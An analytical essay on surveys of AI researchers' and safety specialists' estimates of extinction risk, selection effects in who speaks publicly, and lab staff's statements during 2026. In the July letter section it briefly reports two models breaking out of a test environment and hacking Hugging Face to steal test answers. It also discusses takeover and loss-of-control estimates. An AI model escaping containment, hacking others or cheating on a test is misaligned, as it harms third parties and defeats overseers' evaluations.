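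An audience that heard enough extreme views could, in principle, average them into a sensible one. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors largely cancelled out. The hedgehogs' average also beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. But Tetlock asked all of them the same questions and gave each the same weight. Someone who has seen one interview with Yudkowsky and one with LeCun is more likely to pick a side, or to decide that nobody knows, than to average the two views.

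## Finding out what researchers say when they are surveyed

Surveys can reach researchers who never give interviews. The organisers usually take names from a list of published authors, and a Nobel laureate's answer counts the same as an unknown student's. Respondents can also answer without their employer finding out. But people choose whether to answer, and most ignore the invitation, so a survey can have its own selection effect. The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, gives a first indication of how large that effect could be.

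### What worries AI researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues started with 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed a survey to 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random, and later sent two reminders. Within about a month, 7,595 people had started the survey and 5,318 had finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, from only 4.3% of the people invited. The published response rate is higher, at 7.6%, because it includes everyone who started the survey.

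More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The survey was only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China. The results are therefore a better guide to the views of Western academics than to those of Chinese researchers or frontier-lab staff.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. By comparison, 28% of the British public thought the risks outweighed the benefits in a 2023 government survey.

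The question about people's greatest worry received 3,718 answers, and the team sorted each into up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, compared with 4.0% for alignment and control and 3.4% for existential risk.

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It had separate ones for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One person in the safety category wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", which another team might have counted as existential risk. All five categories together cover at most 12% of researchers, and fewer if some answers fell into several, so at least 88% had a different greatest worry.

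*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by a member of the survey team for the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, goes too far when it answers in its subtitle that "our survey suggests not". People's greatest worry is a poor guide to their other concerns.

Researchers who expected AGI were also more likely to worry about extinction. About half of the respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not. The sceptics were much more likely to name hype. As Tech Brew points out, the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some researchers who dismissed AGI in mid-2024 have probably changed their minds since, but the survey can't show how many.

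### Where the median of 5% comes from

The best-known risk estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that had surveyed AI researchers three times by 2023. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading venues, and 2,778 (about one in seven) answered.

Respondents answered one of the three extinction questions and a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. For the latter, they had to assume that someone eventually builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that three of the four wordings produced a median of 5% and the other produced 10%, so the result doesn't depend on a single phrase.

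Despite the median of 5%, 68% of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers considered a very wide range of futures possible. Of the optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Campaigners and sceptics can quote the same survey for opposite purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, cites the 38% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. A sceptic could reply that the other 62% put the chance below 10%.

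### Criticism of the wording and the sample

Some AI researchers think AI Impacts' questions produce alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions take the "AI-doomer" perspective. He also disliked having to assume that human-level AI will arrive. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do.

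Specifying a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates, since the wording that mentioned loss of control produced the higher median. Van Erven's complaint is a better argument that the answers are vague than that they are too high.

Dietterich read the questions and refused to take part, which affects the sample as well as the wording. If people who reject the idea of AI doom tend to refuse, the survey will miss many low estimates and its median will be too high. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face also did not answer her invitation, but only because she ignores requests for work from strangers. Non-responses like hers would not bias the estimate unless busy people hold different views. She suspected that they might, because junior researchers, who get fewer emails and are more eager to be heard, would be more likely to respond.

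Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Many people at those conferences work on present harms such as discrimination, so including them would probably have lowered the average risk estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain, since those conferences are a small part of AI research.

Critics also mention that AI Impacts has received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction from AI as a priority. Grace replied that her colleagues' views are more varied than people think, and that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against AI doom. The funding could have influenced her questions, but it doesn't explain why respondents chose 5% when they could have written zero.

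### The missing newer edition

The benchmark is now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog still didn't list them in January 2026. In November 2026, Kauk compared the risk estimates of 241 language models with the AI researchers' answers from 2023.

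Attitudes may have hardened since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Supporting a slowdown doesn't require a high risk estimate, though. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might consider that far too high to accept, and another might want a slowdown to protect jobs.

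### How safety researchers differ from other AI researchers

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Safety researchers agreed much less than academics that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, averaging 1.29 against 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement. They were more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40).

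The safety researchers' averages seem to come from fewer people than the survey's size suggests. All nine averages that Field published for them match multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements. Changing one person's answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the group's average on that statement by more than half a point. The gap on turning off AI is too large for one person to have created, but smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

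The groups disagreed less about whether the subject deserves attention. Asked whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, academics averaged 3.95, people in industry 3.71, and safety researchers 4.71. Many academics therefore think safety researchers exaggerate the danger but are right to study it.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them, and one survey can't separate these explanations.

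### What safety leaders said in February 2026

A larger group of safety specialists answered a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. The organisers published the answers of 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the estimates were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people (15% of the group) gave estimates of 70% or more.

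The summit's median of 25% is five times the AI researchers' 5%, but the two questions differ. Grace and colleagues asked about harm from AI, whereas the summit's question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of the 25% must reflect other dangers. But the summit's question stopped at 2100, which would tend to lower the answers.

Permanent disempowerment includes some outcomes much less frightening than extinction. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

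Buck Shlegeris's comment in the online discussion of the results shows how large the difference can be. He put the chance of AI taking over within ten years at about 35%, and he mostly agreed with another researcher's estimate that a takeover would have roughly a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover. Depending on which number a journalist used, Shlegeris could look more pessimistic than most of the summit or close to an ordinary AI researcher.

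### Objections to the summit's sample

In the same discussion, one critic argued that the organisers had partly invited people who already shared their outlook, and that the summit represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The critic also thought that essays by prominent community members, which the organisers had recommended to attendees, could have influenced the answers. An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views, but thought many people had probably completed the survey before reading the essays.

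Another critic listed groups that the usual invitations might miss, including people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic AI researchers and people who study how AI systems and institutions interact. An attendee thought that about half of the groups on the list had decent representation. More people from MIRI would probably raise the average, and more academics would probably lower it, so the objection doesn't show that 25% is too high or too low.

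A third commenter mentioned people who worry about AI but expect AGI to take a long time. They often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Their absence matters a lot if the aim is to learn what everyone who studies the harms of AI believes, but much less if the aim is to compare Yudkowsky with other people who work on extinction risk.

The summit's attendees were less pessimistic than the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, although the Harvard question covered only AI. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can evidently be more worried than many who work on it.

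### Bensinger's test of anonymous and public estimates

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey comes closest to testing directly whether researchers sound milder in public than in private. Bensinger had talked to people at several organisations, and they seemed to him more worried than published estimates implied. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered over 23 days.

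He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean was about 30%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer to that question was 30% and the mean was about 40%.

Some people had expected the answers to be more pessimistic, and others less. Bensinger had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his question about safety research. Only 11 of the 19 researchers who fitted that description did. One reader had forecast a median of 10% among all respondents to that question, but the actual median was 20%. Another reader, who kept a database of about 15 earlier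 estimates, ranked the survey's results around fourth highest.

The published estimates were lower than the ones Bensinger collected, but they came from a different group of people, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that researchers understate their concern in public. Optimists might have been more willing to publish, as Bensinger suspected, and that could explain the gap.

### The parallel survey

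Other researchers surveyed safety and governance specialists at around the same time and got a median of only 10%. One of the researchers joined the discussion of Bensinger's results to help explain the difference.

| | Bensinger's wrong-goals question | The parallel survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 44 | 75 |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 5 of 27 | 1 of 43 |
| Outcome | A future drastically worse than it could have been | Existential catastrophe |
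| Cause | AI systems not doing what their deployers want | Any avoidable failure in developing, using or governing AI |
| Form of answer | Any probability | A choice from a list |
| Median | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | About 40% | 23% |

The parallel survey covered more causes, including people deliberately misusing AI, so other things being equal it should have produced higher estimates. The means differed by 17 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If answers to both surveys varied about as much as those at the summit, chance would typically produce a difference of about five points.

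MIRI staff account for part of the gap between the two surveys. The five respondents to Bensinger's survey who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 80% on the wrong-goals question, and removing them lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may also have worked there. Removing both groups lowers the mean to 28%, fairly close to the parallel survey's 23%. But the median falls only to 26%, well above the parallel survey's 10%, so the typical respondent outside MIRI was also more pessimistic in Bensinger's survey.

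MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people Bensinger invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were not much more likely to answer than other people. Their share was large mostly because he contacted few organisations. The parallel survey went to many more groups, including several that did not focus mainly on advanced AI.

The wording probably mattered as well. "Drastically worse than it could have been" can describe a good future that falls far short of the best possible one. Bensinger thought that losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify, while others were thinking of losing nearly all of it. One respondent answered 50% to the wrong-goals question but added that on a narrower reading the answer would be about 15%. If a few more respondents also used the broader reading, the wording could explain much of the gap.

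Many earlier public estimates also had a time limit, such as the next century, while Bensinger's questions had none. In the parallel survey, the median fell from 10% to 5% when the question covered only the next 50 years.

The answer choices in the parallel survey may have lowered its results. Fourteen were below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two were above 90%. A respondent without a firm opinion could easily have taken the many small numbers as a sign that low answers were normal. The median of 10% could therefore be too low, just as Bensinger's 30% could be too high.

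Bensinger also worried about his own influence. Some respondents had followed the online debate that led to the survey and knew that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, so they may have moved their answers towards his. The survey wasn't fully anonymous either. He removed names before publishing the answers, but he could see who some of the respondents were. That would have given people a reason to please him, though they had less to fear from him than from a newspaper.

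These explanations leave little clear evidence that people shaded their public estimates in 2021. Bensinger's result fits his suspicion, but the parallel survey, which also kept individual answers private, had a median no higher than many published estimates. A better test would be to ask a large group of researchers the same question and tell a randomly chosen half that their names would appear next to their answers. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure shading without the effects of employer, wording or who had volunteered to speak.

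### Where well-known speakers fall

The surveys show how unusual the famous estimates are. Most of the figures below come from the list in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which dates from August 2025 and doesn't say when each person gave their number. The last column compares them with the summit's 59 answers.

| Speaker | Risk estimate | Date | Compared with the summit's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | 2025 list | Above all of them |
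| Dan Hendrycks | Above 80% | 2025 list | In the top 15% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | June 2024 | In the top 15% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 2025 list | At the top of the middle half |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 2023 | Slightly below the median |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | 2025 list | At or below the median |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | 2025 list | Below the median |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | 2025 list | Below all of them |

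Yudkowsky is therefore an outlier even among people who lead work on existential risk, most of whom would think he is much too confident of disaster. Anyone who took his view as typical of the field would be badly wrong. Hinton and Bengio are less pessimistic than the median safety leader, so they would be poor examples of pessimists getting more attention than calmer colleagues in safety.

The comparison is rough because the speakers answered different questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Amodei describing something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. The summit's question also included causes other than AI, so its median for AI alone would be lower than 25%, which would bring Hinton and Bengio closer to the middle.

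Hinton's position also depends on which figure is right. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50%, taken from a list on Wikipedia. That would put him at the top of the summit's middle half instead of below its median. A commenter on Bensinger's survey suggested asking people separately for their own judgement and for their estimate after taking other experts' views into account. A person could honestly give two very different numbers, and a list that includes only one would not show which it was.

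The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in September 2026 Neel Nanda, who had refused to give a number in his earlier interview, said the chance of extinction was "at least" 10% and called this "ridiculously high". Ten per cent is a minimum, so his actual estimate could be higher.

The Anthropic researcher in the CBS News headline was Evan Hubinger, and his figure was also a minimum. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his estimate as more than 10% "within the next decade". She then describes it as a one-in-ten chance, and later as a chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which is about six years before the end of the period Hubinger gave. His estimate for the period to 2100 would presumably be higher, so readers who compare his 10% with the summit's 25% could mistake him for one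 of the summit's optimists.

Paul Christiano is on the 2025 list at 46%, well above the summit's median. In September 2026, Chivers reports, he warned about losing control of AI "in the very near term". He gave no number, so readers can't tell whether he had become more pessimistic or was describing the same risk more urgently.

### How entry into the field raises its average

We can also use the formula for visible speakers to show how much selection into the field could raise the field's average, by replacing the chance of being heard with the chance of joining it.

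Suppose the 1,000 invented researchers are AI researchers in general, with a mean estimate of 15.8% and a median of 10%. Over several years, 1% of those who put the risk at 2% move into safety work, as do 3% of those at 10%, 10% of those at 25%, and 15% of those at 70%. The new safety field has 48 members, with a mean estimate of about 34% and a median of 25%.

These match the summit's mean and median because I chose the rates to make them match. That is easy with four adjustable numbers, so the match is not evidence that real researchers moved this way. The calculation does show that a safety field can become far more worried than the researchers it recruits from without anyone changing their mind, exaggerating or learning anything new.

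The researchers who stay behind hardly change. Their mean falls from 15.8% to 14.9%, because fewer than one in twenty left.

Selection is only one possible explanation. People who join the field spend years studying the arguments, which should make them more worried if the arguments are good. They also spend those years among worried colleagues, which could make them more worried even if the arguments are bad. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask the same people for their risk estimates before they joined and again several years later, including those who had since left.

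Some critics add that safety researchers have a financial motive, since their jobs and status depend on other people believing that the risk is high. In an online debate about why safety researchers give higher estimates than professional forecasters, one participant replied that the argument applies equally to AI developers, who profit when people believe the risk is low. Another doubted that anyone seeking money or fame would choose safety research. Incentives may influence both researchers and developers, but the argument can't show which group is closer to the truth, because it can be used against either.

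People who enter the field probably also tend to expect AGI sooner than those who don't. Someone who expects AGI in a century has less reason to make its safety their career than someone who expects it in ten years. The summit's median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, although they answered more than two years earlier and about a more demanding milestone. Summit attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only a small part of the differences in risk estimates within the group.

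## Checking the account against what lab staff said in 2026

If employers mainly keep moderately worried researchers out of the debate, the risk estimates the public hears should fall when lab staff start to speak. If staff have mainly been softening their views, their statements should become more alarming. Unusually many lab staff spoke publicly in the summer and autumn of 2026, which partly tested both predictions.

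### The July letter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. On 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

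The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development, not an immediate slowdown. They warned that AI might advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but they did not mention extinction or give a probability.

Many of the signatories were very senior. Dario Amodei signed with his Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. So did Anca Dragan, who runs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day. The published count had reached 1,324 signatures by 2 August, when Willison (2026) summarised that summer's appeals in *Open letters about AI development*.

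Ten months earlier, Neel Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for every lab to be shut down. The July letter, which he signed, had more than 1,000 names. It doesn't show that he was wrong, because he was talking about people who would ask the government to stop their own employer, while the July signatories asked for tools that might never be used. Their bosses also signed, and an AI system had recently attacked another business.

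Some signatories would have gone further. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the launch-day list with the 70 comments signatories attached. David Clyde, who works on training new models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, called the race "deadly" and wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow it down.

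Others were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to control the pace could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

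### What a signature reveals

A signature on the letter is weak evidence of a person's risk estimate. Hadfield and Marcus Williams of OpenAI both signed it, and Williams reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a slowdown.

The organisers needed wording that both of them could accept. Mowshowitz strongly supported the letter and thought its vagueness was deliberate and correct, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares went through it clause by clause and accused it of "softpedaling". The opening says AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares thought this was a strange way to describe experts who disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%.

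Toning a statement up or down so that a group can agree on it is different from doing so under pressure from an employer. Gao and Clyde used much starker language in comments under their own names than in the joint text, and their employers evidently had not stopped them. The joint text also left out Hadfield's reassurance, so calm views were omitted as well as frightened ones.

Anonymous signatures are better evidence that some staff were nervous. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, even though the letter was mildly worded and the head of Anthropic had signed it. Some may have feared their managers, while others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or keep future employers from finding their names.

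The number of signatures also looks less impressive compared with the size of the companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of names on the website by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
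| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. The employee counts include recruiters and sales staff, only a few of whom signed, so the share among researchers alone was probably higher. The Google row compares signatures from across Google with an employee count that seems to cover only DeepMind, so the real share at DeepMind was lower.

About 96% of the staff in the table did not sign the letter. They may have disagreed with it, missed it, disliked petitions or wanted something stronger. The letter is therefore consistent with nearly all staff being worried, or only a determined minority.

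Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. Signing was safer for them because their chief executive had signed, though OpenAI's chief scientist had too. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so it probably attracts more worried people. The signatures don't show whether its staff signed more often because they felt freer to speak or because their beliefs were different.

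### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was not a safety researcher, so selection into the safety field can't explain his alarm.

Coxon accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard them express fear in private.

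Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. He told her he had nothing more to gain from raising the company's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, as it was with Daniel Kokotajlo, but it doesn't suggest that he was typical, because a colleague who had the same fears but cared more about the money could have stayed two more months.

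His departure also doesn't show that he was more afraid than the people he left behind. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he disagreed with its leaders specifically about whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race. On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that they agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote in an essay that pacing did not mean halting training.

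Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal*, which came out shortly before his posts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the biggest labs, suspected that Coxon had also told safety campaigners about the announcement that morning and asked them to spread the word. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he describes this as normal practice and considers Coxon genuine. But the planned publicity means that the episode reflected Coxon's own urgency and the news media's appetite for a stark story, as well as the end of his employer's restraint.

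### What the staff who replied said

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Coxon was less senior than Leike and said much the same thing. One difference was that current lab staff publicly agreed with Coxon.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thinks the chance of AI killing all humans is ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad within the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

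Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several of the replies two days after the resignation, with the number of views each had by then.

| Person | Employer | Probability of extinction given | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade | 40.2 million |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic | None | 2.0 million |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | None | 1.0 million |
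| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Did not know | 0.5 million |

Wang, who had also worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Thomas said he would give up his equity to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, and he expected many colleagues to feel the same. Neither gave a numerical estimate of the danger.

Jason Wolfe's reply was the most cautious. "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," he wrote, but he added that AI could go badly in several ways and that the current pace was "frankly terrifying". Zeteo nevertheless included him in a list of nine experts, under a headline that described them as warning that AI could kill everyone very soon.

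Hubinger's post had about 80 times as many views as Wolfe's. Hubinger has a more senior job, works for the company that Coxon had just left, and posted three hours earlier, so the number in his post can't fully explain the gap. But his was the reply that newspapers quoted, and a reporter would struggle to write a headline about Wolfe's uncertainty.

The non-profit Palisade Research recorded video statements from current and former lab staff for a project called frominside.ai, which The Jerusalem Post reported on 29 September. Nanda gave his estimate of "at least" 10% in one of these videos. In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing "kind of blindfolded" and that nobody could tell whether the result would be a cure for cancer, mass unemployment or everyone's death. Geoffrey Irving said it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be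 direct".

Palisade works on AI safety and wanted to bring insiders' worries to the public. A researcher who thought those worries were overblown would have had little reason to appear in one of its videos.

### Whether senior staff soften their views

Coxon had worked with the executives he accused of shading, but he named none of them and gave no before-and-after figures. Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" in reply to the post that contained the accusation, but the rest of his reply was about extinction and Anthropic's lack of a plan.

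Axios said its journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the labs for months, and that these people sounded "increasingly spooked". That supports Coxon's claim that staff were afraid in private, but it doesn't show how many were, because people who want to tell a reporter about their fears are easier to find than people who have none.

Anthropic's official response was milder than its employees' posts. The company told CBS News that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while its head of alignment science told the public that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Hall remarked in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply. Someone who heard only from the press office would have had a much calmer picture of Anthropic.

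In 2025 Nanda refused to give 80,000 Hours a risk estimate, and he later warned on LessWrong that the interview might mislead viewers who thought he was fully speaking his mind. In July 2026 he wrote that having the option to change pace was "obviously good", and in September he gave a figure. He may have become more willing to say what he had long believed, or recent events may have changed his mind. His earlier refusal is weak evidence that he was shading his views, because the reason he gave had nothing to do with his employer.

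Amodei is a poor example of an executive who hides his fears. He had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is higher than the minimum that either Hubinger or Nanda gave. Although that estimate was already public, he could still soften his words in other ways, for instance by discussing the benefits at greater length.

Some critics suspected exaggeration instead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing. The idea behind fear marketing is that a product seems more valuable if it is powerful enough to end the world. Thomas angrily denied the marketing charge in his reply, and Coxon had just given up the shares that such marketing would have made more valuable. Hubinger also admitted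 that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem, which would be an odd admission in a post meant to attract investors.

If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, senior staff who understate their concern in public could sound typical of their lab. For example, senior researchers might put the risk at 25% and junior ones at 15%. If the senior researchers say 15% in interviews, they understate their own view but give the public an accurate picture of what junior staff believe.

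The July letter fits Marks's claim, since far more than 4% of the best-known people at the labs signed it. But the organisers seem to have focused on recruiting senior people, and Marks offered no survey. Senior people at Anthropic may also be more worried because many of them joined early, when a job there appealed mostly to people who feared AI.

### Who had no reason to reply

As paddo noted, nobody senior at either lab publicly told Coxon that he was wrong. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because saying nothing was much easier than disagreeing. If an Anthropic researcher who thought extinction was very unlikely had posted a reply, many readers would have taken it for company propaganda. The researcher would also have had to argue, in front of a huge audience, with a colleague who had just given up his job.

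Suppose the labs in the invented field of 1,000 researchers employ half of each group and keep them all quiet. The speakers outside the labs have a mean estimate of 46%. Then someone resigns, and one in ten of the lab researchers who put the risk at 10% or more posts a message of support. Those at 2% see no reason to join in. The 30 lab researchers who reply have a mean estimate of 25%, which lowers the mean among all visible speakers to about 34%.

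The prediction about moderates has come true in this example, since the public average has fallen. But all 30 replies express concern, and none comes from the 200 lab researchers who put the risk at 2%. Someone who treated the replies as a sample of the labs would estimate the labs' mean at 25%, when it is 15.8%, and would think everyone there was concerned.

The real replies had similar gaps. Most of the staff who became famous that week worked at Anthropic, and most worked on safety. They also replied when agreement was drawing attention and sympathy from politicians in both parties.

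Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once they see others do so safely. Such a cascade could ease the kind of fear that a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind described in the 2025 LessWrong debate. He wrote that he had felt a vague dread of speaking publicly, though in hindsight he could often find nothing specific to fear. A reply from a senior colleague like Hubinger could greatly reduce such dread.

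Lichtenberg suggested a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade. This is Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. The belief may be true, but the number of people repeating it is poor evidence for it. Lichtenberg warned that a cascade can make agreement look much more widespread than it is.

The two cascades would produce different evidence. If staff were revealing opinions they already held, earlier anonymous surveys should have found the same concern, and several did. More than a thousand lab employees had also signed a warning about loss of control six weeks before Coxon resigned. This shows that the concern was not new, but not how many lab staff had estimates as high as Hubinger's. Hubinger himself had already been speaking openly, and in the 2025 debate Soares cited him as someone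 who could speak bluntly and keep his job at Anthropic.

A researcher who had recently left a top lab told CNN that "a majority would say there's some chance of it killing everyone". Lambert thought that many frontier-lab employees shared Coxon's views but was not sure that most did. Both guesses about the majority view could be right, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% believes there is some chance of it without sharing Coxon's belief that the labs are gambling with people's lives.

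Lambert himself thought complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he took the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously. He thought that many people at the labs, especially Anthropic, had lost touch with the outside world, and that this distorted their forecasts. Insiders could reply that they had seen models Lambert had not. His view shows that even an accurate account of lab staff would not represent AI researchers as a whole.

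The most open doubts among lab staff were about the pace of development, not extinction. A few hours before Coxon's first post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure". Hadfield had gone further in July, writing that the pace was not yet dangerous. Lab staff can hold such views and express them publicly, but those who did got a tiny share of the attention.

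### Lower figures and greater alarm

The lab staff who gave figures mostly sounded milder than the best-known pessimists. Hubinger's "more than 10%" and Nanda's "at least 10%" are far below Yudkowsky's 95% or Kokotajlo's 70%. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure to the 10% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2022 when asked about losing control of AI. But Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, and both he and Nanda gave minimums. Williams's 70% is as high as Kokotajlo's, though it comes with conditions.

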